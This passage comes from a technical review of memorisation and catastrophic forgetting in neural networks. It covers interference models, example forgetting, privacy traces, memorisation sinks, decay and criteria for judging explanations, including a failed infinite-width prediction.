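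The collapse in the speech models may instead have happened because the first updates were too large. The main experiments had no warm-up, the usual period in which the learning rate rises gradually. A shift towards the new answers should also have made the models better at the dialects, but recognition of dialects and Mandarin failed together. When Wang and colleagues combined layers from the pretrained model with layers from the collapsed one, they found mismatches at depths that varied between models and training steps, and these mismatches weakened as recognition recovered. This pattern fits a general disruption at least as well as a common shift.

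The explanations of slow loss also lead to different predictions. In Palit and colleagues' equations, the learning rate only rescales time, so halving it should double the time erosion takes. If erosion comes from noise, as in Luo and colleagues' account, halving the rate should quadruple that time. Repeating the biography experiment at several learning rates, and measuring erosion as well as collapse, could distinguish the two explanations, though both processes may occur together.

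Masip and colleagues' framework could connect these findings, because a shared shift that keeps the facts distinct is mainly a readout problem, while the slow drift of individual representations can reduce capacity. But their case study compared the vision transformer only after whole tasks, so it could not have revealed a collapse that reverses within a hundred steps.

None of these studies included a language model close in size to current frontier systems. The inverse-square scaling was shown only in one small transformer, and the recovery of old facts in a pretrained model only in OLMo 2 1B. Nobody has yet shown how long suppressed knowledge survives in a large model under an ordinary fine-tuning schedule, where the learning rate usually changes over time. Luo and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning to future work. It causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning by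 the usual scores, but it is unknown whether it avoids the common shift, the slow drift or both.

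## Explaining memorisation and forgetting together

The first section described how networks can easily store arbitrary labels but also quickly forget sums that follow regular rules. The simplest possible explanation for both is interference. Every fact is stored in the same weights, so adding a new one distorts the others. A memory small enough to work out by hand shows how much interference can explain.

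### A memory that adds its facts together

Let each fact consist of a key *k*, which stands for the question, and a value *v*, which stands for the answer. Both are random vectors of length 1 with *d* numbers each. The memory is a *d* × *d* matrix *W*, and storing a fact means adding one product to it:

*W* ← *W* + *v* *k*ᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by the key of fact *j* looks up its answer:

*W* *k*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + Σᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) *v*ᵢ

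The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other facts. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/*d*, and the values point in unrelated directions, so *m* later facts add squared noise of about *m*/*d* to an old one. If *d* is 1,000, ten later facts add about 0.01 and a thousand add about 1, which is the squared length of the right answer.

In this memory, the operation that memorises new facts also damages old ones, but it doesn't erase them. Anyone who knew all the other facts could subtract their products and recover the old answer exactly.

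Noise of 1 also interferes little with any one answer, because it is spread over 1,000 directions. If the memory only has to pick the best match from a list of possible answers, the right one scores about 1, while the wrong ones typically score within a few hundredths of zero. Errors become common only after roughly 100,000 facts, when wrong answers typically score about 0.3 from zero. Performance declines gradually, unlike the collapse that McCloskey and Cohen saw in 1989.

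### How trained networks differ

The additive memory treats all facts alike, whatever their age, because earlier facts add as much noise as later ones. Gradient descent does not. In a single linear layer with a squared loss, it also adds products, but it scales them by the remaining error:

*W* ← *W* + η (*v* − *W* *k*) *k*ᵀ

Training repeats its steps on a new fact until the answer is right, which includes cancelling the noise from earlier facts. The newest fact therefore fits perfectly, but these steps damage the older ones. If training keeps revisiting all the facts, the weights can settle on values that fit up to *d* facts exactly, provided that no key is a linear combination of the others. This helps to explain how repetition kept the random labels in memory.

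Real keys also overlap much more than random ones. If every pair of keys had a dot product of 0.5, ten later facts would add squared noise of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 instead of 0.01. In the normalised associative memory of the previous section, such overlap helped turn gradual forgetting into a collapse. Finally, because a deep network learns its keys, training on new data can change the key that an old question produces, so that it no longer matches the key used to store the answer.

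### Forgetting within a single dataset

If interference causes forgetting, a network should forget even when its task never changes. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, tested this on ordinary shuffled datasets. They counted a forgetting event whenever a network classified a training image correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong again. 91.7% of MNIST images were unforgettable in all five runs, but only 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images were, although the CIFAR-10 network finished with a test error of 4%.

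Chance does not explain these forgetting events. The number per image had a correlation of 0.89 between runs. When the researchers shuffled the gradients to make the updates random, no image had more than two events. When they gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, those images had the most forgetting events, and none was unforgettable.

Toneva and colleagues also divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two random halves and trained a network on each in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. The network lost some accuracy on the half it was not training on, even though both halves came from the same source. In another version, one half contained only unforgettable images and the other only images with at least one forgetting event. Training on the forgettable images reduced accuracy on the unforgettable ones only slightly, whereas training on the unforgettable images greatly reduced accuracy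 on the forgettable ones. The additive memory cannot produce this asymmetry, because none of its facts helps to preserve another. In a trained network, learning from every other picture of a ship helps to preserve the correct classification of a typical one.

Mislabelled images and rare but valid ones both lack such support, yet networks forget them at different rates. Researchers can compare them by fine-tuning a trained network on a second portion of the same data and recording when it forgets each original example. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, calls this measure second-split forgetting time. Maini and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022, found that networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones comparatively slowly. A rare image still shares some features with others in its class, while a wrong label is contradicted by the other examples.

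Memorising may in turn damage what a network has learned about images outside its training set. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, measured the share of test images that a network classified correctly at some epoch but wrongly at the end of training. With noisy labels, many of these losses occurred while the network was memorising the noise. Smaller losses occurred without added noise, even while overall accuracy rose, and on ImageNet they increased with network size. The timing fits the idea that memorising causes some of the forgetting, but networks also learn general patterns in the same epochs, and these could displace earlier correct answers too.

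### Learned first, forgotten last

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, linked forgetting to the order of learning. They split CIFAR-100 into two tasks and trained ten networks for 100 epochs on each. They measured how quickly a network learned an image by the share of first-task epochs in which it classified the image correctly. The networks mostly kept the images they had learned quickly and lost the slowly learned ones soon after the second task began. Replay did not change this order. When networks replayed 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 stored images, those with more replay remembered most of what the others did, plus some images that took longer to learn.

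Hacohen and Tuytelaars report a correlation of 0.995 between learning speed and retention, but this overstates how well speed predicts whether a single image is remembered. They grouped images that a similar share of the networks remembered and averaged the learning speeds within each group, which removes most of the scatter. They also counted an image as remembered only if the network classified it correctly after both tasks. An image that the network never learned therefore has a low speed and counts as not remembered, which raises the correlation even though there was nothing to forget. Toneva and colleagues compared individual images in a single dataset and found a weaker correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first learned an image and how often it forgot that image.

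The order does not establish a cause either. Images that resemble many others may be learned quickly and then retained because training on the similar images reinforces them. In a 100-epoch run, an image learned in epoch 3 also gets another 97 epochs of training, whereas one learned in epoch 90 gets only ten.

### Traces that outlast the right answer

Privacy researchers ask whether someone can still detect that a model trained on a particular example, rather than whether the model gets it right. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) added extra examples to the training data, removed them, and tracked how well two kinds of attack worked as training continued. One predicts whether an image was in the training data. The other ranks an inserted text, called a canary, against all the alternatives that could have been inserted.

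The traces faded in image, speech and language models. In a speech model that had seen each canary 20 times, the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps of their removal. In a language model with 110 million parameters, traces of canaries made of random tokens fell to chance level within 10,000 steps. More repetition slowed the fading, and traces of hard images lasted longer than traces of easy ones.

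This last result seems to contradict the finding that networks lose hard examples first. The two can be reconciled because an accuracy test asks whether the right answer still wins, while a privacy test compares the model with one that never saw the example. Suppose that a network sorts images into two classes and gives these probabilities to the right label:

| Example | If never trained on | Just after training on it | Much later |
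|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 90% | 40% |
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 95.5% |

By the accuracy test, the network has forgotten the hard example, because 40% is below the competing 60%. But the hard example has left a large trace, 35 points above the untrained level, while the easy example's trace has almost vanished.

Whether a trace counts as forgotten also depends on what the attacker knows. Jagielski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on images of clothing in a fixed order, and gave the attacker the full dataset and that order. The attacker could repeat the training with and without the inserted examples and check which result matched the original model. The attack was still 97% accurate after 95 further epochs. Subtracting the later facts from the additive memory works for the same reason. In both cases, forgetting means that later updates hide the trace from anyone who doesn't know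 what those updates were.

They proved a matching result for a model that estimates an average from random samples. The bound on how well anyone can tell which of two examples came first shrinks in proportion to 1/*k* after *k* further steps. But an example's influence does not always fade. In a clustering problem they constructed, one unusual point led the algorithm to a different solution, and later data never reversed this.

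### Highly memorised examples in continual learning

These studies mostly used one dataset or one kind of task. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) examined memorised examples over a longer sequence of tasks. They calculated Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 from 250 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and treated images that scored above 0.25 as memorised. They then split the dataset into ten class-incremental tasks and tracked accuracy on the memorised images.

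Images from the first ten classes scored higher when the network also had to learn 20, 50 or 100 classes. Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network with fixed capacity must then learn more general features, which cover fewer unusual images. Part of the rise could have a simpler cause, which is that a network that has not seen an image is more likely to misclassify it when there are more classes to choose from, and this alone raises the score.

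What happened to memorised images during the sequence depended on access to old data:

- **A buffer of 500 images.** Accuracy on memorised images started near 100%, fell sharply over the next two tasks, and then declined at about the same rate as accuracy on test images.
- **All old data.** Accuracy on memorised images declined slowly but stayed high.
- **No old data.** The researchers used Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs. It learned these images less well in the first place, and accuracy on them dropped after each switch, though not immediately to zero.

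Kozal and colleagues conclude that networks forget highly memorised images faster than ordinary ones. To some extent this follows from the definition of the memorisation score. The higher an image's score, the more the network's accuracy on it drops when the network loses all the information specific to that image. For a typical image, the same kind of loss barely affects accuracy, because the network can still classify it using what it learned from other images. A faster drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that memorised information is easier to erase from the weights. Another limitation is that they compared memorised training images with test images, which the network had never seen and classified less accurately to begin with.

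Kozal and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: the scores come from networks that trained on all the classes together, and a network that learns in sequence may memorise different images. Linear probes gave some evidence of this, because they could classify many high-scoring images from the activations of a network that had not yet trained on the task those images belonged to. But the probes had trained on data from that task, so they may have fitted some of the labels themselves.

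To choose which images to replay, the researchers needed a cheaper score. They used the training step after which the network always classified an image correctly, so a late step indicates high memorisation. With a buffer of 500 images, storing those with the lowest scores gave a final accuracy of 25.9%, compared with 22.1% for a random selection and 17.3% for the highest scores. They then tried larger buffers, and also reserved a tenth of the space for each task for the highest-scoring images:

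| Images stored | Lowest scores: accuracy | Change with a tenth reserved | Middle scores: accuracy | Change with a tenth reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.2 | −0.07 | 40.5 | +0.25 |
| 5,000 | 52.6 | −0.18 | 52.8 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 59.6 | +0.05 | 59.9 | +0.28 |
| 20,000 | 64.8 | +0.10 | 64.6 | +0.36 |

Kozal and colleagues infer that memorised images matter more as the buffer grows. The changes are consistent with this, but all are smaller than the variation between runs. Storing only the highest-scoring images also became more competitive in large buffers, but any selection rule would, because different rules select more of the same images as the buffer approaches the size of the training set. A buffer of 20,000 images already holds 40% of the training set.

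The result for small buffers is firmer. Replaying a typical image protects many others like it, far more than replaying an unusual one does. Hacohen and Tuytelaars also found it best to leave out the slowest-learned images, but they left out the quickest-learned ones too, reasoning that the network would remember those anyway.

### Why rarely used neurons keep a repeated text

The evidence for interference so far has come from observing networks as they forget. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) instead changed how much interference different neurons receive. They kept 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer of a language model active for every text and used the other 30% as a pool of "sinks". Each text's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was active, so a repeated text always used the same sinks. They trained the model on 20,000 short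 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each.

A repeated story then leaves its mark in the following way:

1. When the story appears, the update records it in both the shared neurons and its own sinks.
2. Other stories train before it returns. All of them update the shared neurons, which reinforces patterns common to many stories but overwrites details of this one. Only some of them update any given sink.
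3. When the story returns, its sinks still supply much of the text. The loss is therefore small, and the update writes little new detail into the shared neurons.

Suppose each step trains on one story, and 39 other stories come between repetitions of the same story. Those 39 stories change a shared neuron 39 times but a sink only about 12 times (0.3 × 39). Ghosal and colleagues ran a similar test with one text that returned every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that text swung widely between repetitions even late in training, while the model with sinks had smaller swings and a lower loss.

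Removing the sinks after training tests where the model stored the memorised text. An ordinary model had a loss near zero on the repeated stories. After its sinks were removed, the model trained with them had a loss on those stories about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorised them, so its shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. It predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on new ones.

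Using only some of the neurons for each fact reduces interference when the facts have similar keys. In the additive memory, two identical keys have an overlap of 1, which falls to about 0.3 if each fact uses its own random 30% of the units. With unrelated keys, fewer pairs of units would collide, but each collision would be stronger, so the average squared noise would still be *m*/*d*. This is consistent with a theorem by Ghosal and colleagues, in which forgetting depends on how similar the other examples are as well as on how many training steps they receive. Guha and Lakshman applied the same principle to whole tasks by restricting each one to a tenth of the hidden units, which almost eliminated forgetting.

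The experiment shows that protecting neurons from interference makes memorised text accumulate in them, but not that ordinary networks contain such neurons. Ghosal and colleagues found that ordinary models stored repeated stories in much the same neurons they used for language in general. Removing those neurons afterwards damaged the model more than removing strings of random tokens did.

Chang and Khanna (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* by analysing deliberate unlearning, in which training raises the loss on some examples while lowering it on the rest. In a small image network, unlearning was easier when the data contained more noise, because the network had memorised details that pushed the weights in less similar directions. An example is harder to remove, deliberately or accidentally, when it shares more with other examples.

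### Repetition against decay

Interference is not the only way to explain why repeated facts survive. In *Learning Under Forgetting*, Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026) start from a memory in which facts never disturb one another but all of them fade. Each fact has a strength *w*, with a target of 1. At every step the strength shrinks by a fraction δ, and if the fact appears in the data, training first closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. For a fact that appears with probability *p*, the average strength settles at

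*w* = (1 − δ)η*p* / [δ + (1 − δ)η*p*]

With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, a fact that appears once in 20 steps keeps 91% of its full strength, one that appears once in 200 steps keeps 50%, and one that appears once in 2,000 steps keeps 9%. The memory thus retains common facts and loses rare ones, even when the rare ones are important.

Gao and colleagues then trained a small network on 512 arbitrary pairings of inputs and labels, using weight decay to shrink its weights. At one level of decay, the network retained 1% of selected rare pairings, which rose to 82% when those pairings were sampled about 3.4 times as often.

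Timing mattered as much as frequency. In a further experiment, every run used the same 153,600 samples, but extra practice on the selected pairings came either early or late. With late practice, the network retained 99.5% of the selected pairings and none of the others. With early practice, it retained 23% of the selected pairings and 47% of the others. Without weight decay, the timing made little difference to the selected pairings. Late practice also took the place of other pairings in the batches, so weight decay and interference probably acted together.

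The simple memory explains why a threshold exists but not where it lies in a real network. When applied to this network, the formula predicted retention less accurately than the amount of weight decay alone did, and the frequency needed for survival rose far more steeply with decay than the formula implies.

### Recovery before a document returns

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that a network can recover forgotten material before seeing it again, which neither interference from random facts nor steady decay could cause. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten steps on each, and repeated the cycle five times. In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until the model reached about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first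 article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that cycle.

The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order in each cycle. It was much stronger in models with at least 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million. It also occurred in some image networks and, more weakly, in models that started from random weights.

The model never saw two articles in the same context, so it could not learn from the text that one followed another. Yang and colleagues' early evidence suggests that neighbouring articles instead come to have similar representations, so that training on one lowers the loss on the next. When they locally reversed the order, training on an article helped with the one before it almost as much as with the one after it, which favours learned similarity over a memory of the sequence. In terms of the additive memory, the keys and values have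 changed so that interference from neighbours helps instead of harming. Few training sets have such a regular order, so the result is better evidence that interference can help than of how often it does.

### What optimal continual learning would require

All these memories lose something. *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) examines what a learner would need to lose nothing. For each task, the researchers assume a criterion for which weights are acceptable, such as a loss below some limit. A learner is optimal if, after every task, its weights are acceptable for all the tasks so far. The definition assumes that such weights exist.

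A model with two weights shows why learning a new task without forgetting an old one takes memory beyond the weights. Suppose the model has reached (0.5, 0.5). Its old task may have required *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 or *w*₁ = *w*₂, since the current weights satisfy both. If a new task requires *w*₁ = 0, the only weights that satisfy both tasks are (0, 1) in the first case and (0, 0) in the second. A learner that stored only its weights cannot tell which to choose.

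"Perfect memory" therefore means keeping enough information to determine which weights solve every old task, which doesn't necessarily require keeping every example. In the two-weight model, one equation per task is enough. For any linear model that must fit its data exactly, a fixed number of equations is enough, regardless of the number of examples. Deep networks generally have no comparably short summary of the old tasks.

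NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Here the hard problem is finding weights that lie in all the acceptable sets at once, when those sets can have any shape. This is a worst-case result. In linear regression, solving a set of equations is enough to find the common solution, and a real network may do well enough without meeting every criterion. The proof explains why replay has an advantage over methods that keep only a rough summary of old tasks, but it does not predict how much any particular network will forget.

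### Shared mechanism and analogy

Interference is the best candidate for a mechanism behind both memorisation and forgetting, because when Ghosal and colleagues changed it directly, they changed both where a model memorised text and how quickly it lost that text. Decay can produce a similar preference for repeated facts, but under decay the loss of a fact depends on how long ago the network last saw it, while under interference it also depends on what the network has learned since. Palit and colleagues' results fit interference, since the model tended to replace eroded facts with the answer to the most similar new question.

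Other connections between memorisation and forgetting are looser. Networks may learn and forget examples in a particular order because of how typical the examples are, without the learning order itself having any effect. An optimal learner has perfect memory in the sense that it knows what old tasks require, but a memorisation score does not measure that knowledge.

In the additive memory, interference makes arbitrary facts no more fragile than regular ones, because it adds the same noise to every fact. In a trained network, related examples can keep restoring a regular fact, but only the arbitrary fact itself, or a close copy, can restore an arbitrary one. If that is the only difference, a network should forget both kinds equally fast when the new data support neither. Testing this would require regular and arbitrary facts that the network had learned equally well and practised equally often,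 and none of these experiments met those conditions.

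## How to judge whether an explanation succeeds

The earlier sections described several causes of forgetting, including interference between stored facts, updates along sharp directions and shifts that hide old answers. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, but fitting is easy when researchers already know the results. An explanation of forgetting or memorisation should also meet five requirements:

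1. It names the quantity it explains. A cause that lowers accuracy may leave a probe score or the speed of relearning unchanged.
2. It predicts the size of the effect before the experiment. "Forgetting will rise" can come true by luck far more easily than "forgetting will rise from 10 points to between 14 and 16".
3. It survives an intervention. When researchers change the proposed cause and hold the rest steady, the effect changes by roughly the predicted amount.
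4. It excludes rivals, which means that the result would be surprising if a competing explanation were true.
5. It states where it stops holding, for instance beyond a certain training time or below a certain width.

### Why a good fit is not enough

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) use a deliberately absurd theory to illustrate the problem. They rounded the weights of trained networks, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracked performance on new data in two well-known puzzles, grokking and double descent. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. The theory fits both puzzles, but nobody would expect it to fit a third. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Jeffares and van der Schaar call such explanations ad hoc hypotheses.

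A complete description of training is also a poor explanation of forgetting. Anyone with the weights, the data and the training code can calculate every update and reproduce exactly how a network lost an old task, but as Jeffares and van der Schaar point out, this reveals no general principle.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after observing it. He writes that researchers can already predict regularities such as forgetting after retraining and the recitation of training data, but only in closely related settings. He also distinguishes reproducible results, where repeating the method gives statistically similar numbers, from reproducible conclusions, which must also hold under a different set-up.

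A formula can be accurate without showing what causes what. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall two standard examples from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it.

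A formula or correlation can predict forgetting without explaining it. For a weight change of known size, we can use the second-order formula to calculate forgetting from the curvature or the curvature from forgetting, so the formula alone doesn't show which explains the other. Distance from the starting model could also track forgetting without causing it, which is why the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues with specially constructed labels was more informative than their fitted curve.

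### Predictive laws or internal mechanisms

Researchers disagree about what kind of explanation to look for. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would describe how training proceeds through a few aggregate quantities and predict average behaviour, rather than prove bounds for the worst case. They want it to be:

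- fundamental, so that it starts from the rules of training and eventually derives its own assumptions;
- mathematical, with unambiguous statements about quantities;
- predictive, with simple experiments to check each major claim;
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture;
- intuitive;
- useful to engineers and to work on AI safety;
- humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down.

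They see mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify features and computations inside trained networks, as the biology to this physics. They consider it still largely qualitative and heavily reliant on human judgement. Theory could help by checking interpretability's working assumptions, such as that features correspond to directions in the activations or that particular parts of a network carry out a given computation. The analysis of fading features by Masip and colleagues depends on the first assumption. In return, interpretability gives theorists well-defined findings to explain.

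Posner and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is not enough for understanding. They cite models that predicted the orbits of planets well but, judging by probes, had not learned Newton's mechanics. They are writing about machine-learning models used in science, but their warning also applies to theories of training. They concede that philosophers have not agreed on one account of explanation. The most widely shared view is that a good explanation covers many observations with few reusable principles, which Simon and colleagues would accept.

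The two kinds of account explain different aspects of forgetting. A law of training might predict that a model will lose 8% of its correct answers after fine-tuning, without identifying which ones. A study of one model's hidden states might show how a particular fact became unreachable, but not how much another model would forget. These gaps don't refute either account unless its proponents claimed that it filled them.

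How useful learning mechanics has been in practice is disputed. One published critic accepts that a theory of this kind may emerge but considers its applications weak. In the critic's view, the theory has mostly led to more theory, which reproduces what experimenters had already found. The main exception is a set of rules for scaling the learning rate and other settings with network size, including the maximal update parameterisation that Graldi and colleagues used. Developers can use these rules to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. But the critic argues that engineers could have found the rules by trial or with a very simple model. The critic adds that learning mechanics is not intended to explain which algorithm a given network has learned.

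Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and point to partial successes such as scaling laws, better optimisers and methods for tracing outputs to training data. The criticism is more about usefulness than truth. But reproducing known results is the weakest kind of support, so a theory of forgetting that has never predicted a new result fails the second requirement, however elegant it is.

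### Whether forgetting is a laboratory curiosity

Jeffares and van der Schaar also question whether "edge cases", effects that surprise researchers but rarely trouble people who build real systems, deserve explanations of their own. Their examples include double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone. They argue that such effects are mainly valuable as tests of broader theories. For instance, double descent helped prompt researchers, including Feldman, to re-examine memorisation.

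This criticism does not apply to forgetting as a whole, or to memorisation. Forgetting occurs in ordinary fine-tuning, although Harmon and colleagues found that the losses in common pipelines were mostly low to moderate. Nguyen also counts long-term continual learning among the things current systems cannot do. As for memorisation, language models do reproduce their training text.

Many of the experiments use set-ups that are rare in practice, such as training a network on digits with shuffled pixels, then switching abruptly to another shuffle and withholding all the old data, or making a network learn a million random labels. An explanation that works only in such a set-up may be correct but have little practical use. It is more useful if it also predicts something about a normal fine-tuning run, such as which of two training schedules will cause more forgetting. Usefulness is a reason to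 pursue one explanation before another, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

### A prediction that failed: infinitely wide networks

The infinite-width account of forgetting illustrates these requirements. It treats wide networks as lazy, so training should hardly change their weights relative to the size of those weights. The gradients of different tasks should also become closer to perpendicular as width grows, so that training on one task disturbs the others less. Wide networks should therefore forget less, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had observed.

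This account relies on theorems about infinitely wide networks and assumes that real ones are close enough to that limit. The theory itself gives reason to doubt this. The kernel at the start of training approaches its limiting form at a rate of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the width, so halving the gap takes four times the width. In one proof, the required width also grows with the sixth power of the number of layers, so going from two layers to ten multiplies it by 5⁶, or about 15,600. Networks may need less width in practice than the proof requires, so only an experiment can settle whether real ones are close enough to the limit.

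Wenger and colleagues ran one, with five repetitions. They trained shallow networks and WideResNets, a standard image design, at increasing widths:

| | Shallow network | WideResNet, short training | WideResNet, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks | MNIST digits at nine angles | CIFAR10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, split by class | The same |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
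| Epochs per task | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Forgetting as width grows | Falls | Falls | Does not fall |

The relative change in the weights also approached zero in the shallow network, as the account predicts, but it remained large in the fully trained WideResNets, even at widths beyond those used in practice. Wenger and colleagues concluded that the WideResNets were not in the lazy regime, and that width prevents forgetting in practical designs only if training stops before the network has learned each task well.

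Wenger and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of width under short training to an artefact. The wider networks had reached lower peak accuracy on each task, so they had less accuracy to lose. This does not explain the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks had learned new tasks slightly better. The results may differ because Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned each network separately, whereas Wenger and colleagues list a single learning rate for all WideResNets.

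The shallow and practical networks also differ in how they were trained. Their learning rates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the shallow networks were never trained for 50 epochs. Gentler training, as well as their shape, may therefore help explain why the shallow networks agree well with the theory.

The weight measurements need similar care, because training included weight decay. At a constant learning rate and with the published settings, including momentum, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by about 0.01% per step. Training for 50 epochs on each of the five CIFAR10 tasks takes nearly 20,000 steps, which would reduce the weights to about 14% of their initial size, whatever the network's width. Five epochs per task would reduce them to 82%. A large change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that the network relearned its features, though it shows that training departed from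 the theory's idealised conditions.

The prediction still fails, because after full training, extra width did not reduce forgetting in the networks the account was supposed to describe.

### What the later replies changed

Graldi and colleagues replied that longer training makes a network rich. When they revisited the experiment, they tracked how much the neural tangent kernel changed, which is a more direct sign of laziness than the distance the weights travel. The kernel changed more with longer training and with reasonably large learning rates.

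The revised account makes a new prediction, that greater width should stop helping when the designer keeps feature learning constant. Without this prediction, the revision could be ad hoc, since one can always say after the fact that a network was not lazy enough. Experiments with the maximal update parameterisation confirmed the prediction only for rich networks, so the revised account is incomplete.

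Simon and colleagues give a reason why width was the wrong variable. An infinitely wide network can be lazy or rich, depending on whether its output is scaled by 1/√width or 1/width. They conclude that the lazy limit is probably not the right one to study, because it leaves out feature learning.

The bound of Taheri and colleagues, which also covers lazy networks, includes a term proportional to *T*²/√*m*, where *T* is the number of training steps per task and *m* is the network's width. Training for ten times as long, as Wenger and colleagues did, multiplies this term by 100, and the network would have to be 10,000 times as wide to bring it back down. Because this is an upper bound, the factor of 10,000 is not a prediction of the width needed in practice. But the bound does show why a benefit visible after five epochs could vanish after fifty without contradicting the theory of lazy networks.

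In the same analysis, Taheri and colleagues conclude that the regularised form of continual learning in the lazy regime is equivalent to plain training with a different step size, and so does not reduce forgetting. Researchers could test whether a practical network fits this theory by checking whether regularisation protects old tasks better than any change of step size could. If it does, the network is not behaving as the lazy theory describes.

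The original account failed, but its failure was useful. It predicted the direction of a measurable effect, so an experiment could contradict it. Researchers looking for the reason then separated width, feature learning and training time, which the account had treated as one factor. The account had also not stated how wide a network must be or how long it may train. With those limits, it would have made no prediction about ordinary WideResNets.

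### Why understanding lags behind

Simon and colleagues say that neural networks are hard to study because they are complex, not because the way they train is hidden. Researchers can record every weight and rerun every experiment. Nguyen describes one form of this complexity. A question in biology often belongs to a definite level, such as the cell or the molecule, but when a network behaves oddly, it is unclear whether to look at single units, whole layers, the optimiser or the data. Researchers have proposed explanations of forgetting at all of these levels.

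Competing definitions add to the confusion, as a made-up example shows. On a task with two classes, suppose that a narrow network drops from 90% to 70% accuracy and a wide one from 75% to 60%:

| Measure of forgetting | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 15 |
| Share of peak accuracy lost | 22% | 20% |
| Share of accuracy above guessing lost | 50% | 60% |

The wide network forgets less by the first measure, about the same by the second and more by the third. Wenger and colleagues used the first measure, and Graldi and colleagues used the second. Neither measure corrects for guessing, which matters when each task has only two classes.

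The models that theorists can solve leave out much of what distinguishes deep networks. The two main families that Simon and colleagues describe are deep linear networks, which have many layers but can only compute linear functions of their input, and linearised networks, which can compute complicated functions but whose features never change. Some models, such as the teacher-student networks discussed earlier, are non-linear in both their inputs and their parameters, but each covers only part of the problem, and no framework unites them. Taheri and colleagues likewise write that a principled theory of forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent is still largely missing.

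Changing one setting in an experiment often affects forgetting in several ways. For example, raising the learning rate for both tasks makes each step on the new task more damaging to the old one, but may also leave the old task in a flatter minimum. The effect of batch size also depends on the learning rate, since doubling both often leaves the course of plain gradient descent nearly unchanged. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so using one rate for all widths favours some of them, while tuning the rate for each width changes two factors at once.

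No measure of task similarity is generally accepted. Researchers have used the share of pixels left in place, the mixing proportion in a blend of two datasets, the angles between inputs, kernel overlap and measures that include the labels. Two tasks can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another, so the claim that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity means something different under each. The choice of measure also matters when comparing the activations of trained networks. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the metric crucially affects whether networks seem to converge on the same representations.

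The training data for large language models are often undisclosed, and Nguyen notes that outsiders then cannot tell whether they included a benchmark's questions. This makes forgetting harder to measure both before and after fine-tuning. The model may have been reciting memorised answers when it seemed to have an old skill, and the developer's fine-tuning data may contain old material that acts as accidental replay. Showing that a fact is new to the model is just as hard. This is partly why so much of the evidence comes from small models, invented facts and the few language models with public training data.

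Finally, publishing habits favour new findings over tests of existing ones. Nguyen observes that most findings in deep learning come from exploration, and Jeffares and van der Schaar say researchers do too little to compare rival explanations of the same effect. They recommend publishing negative results, sharing code that reproduces an effect, and preregistration, in which researchers record their prediction and planned analysis before running the experiment.

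### A test plan for a new explanation

Suppose that somebody proposes that wide networks forget less because their features change less. A fair test could proceed as follows.

An explanation of forgetting should use a fixed measure, the share of above-chance accuracy on task 1 that the network loses after training on task 2. The raw accuracies should be reported too. If the claim is that knowledge of task 1 survives, the evidence should include results from a newly fitted probe.

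To make the prediction, researchers can train networks with 64 to 512 units per layer and fit the relationship between feature change and forgetting. They then measure feature change alone in networks with 4,096 units, and write down the forgetting that the relationship implies, with a range. They do the same for at least one rival explanation, such as the idea that wide networks merely learn each task less well. If both forecasts fall in the same range, they need a different experiment to tell the explanations apart.

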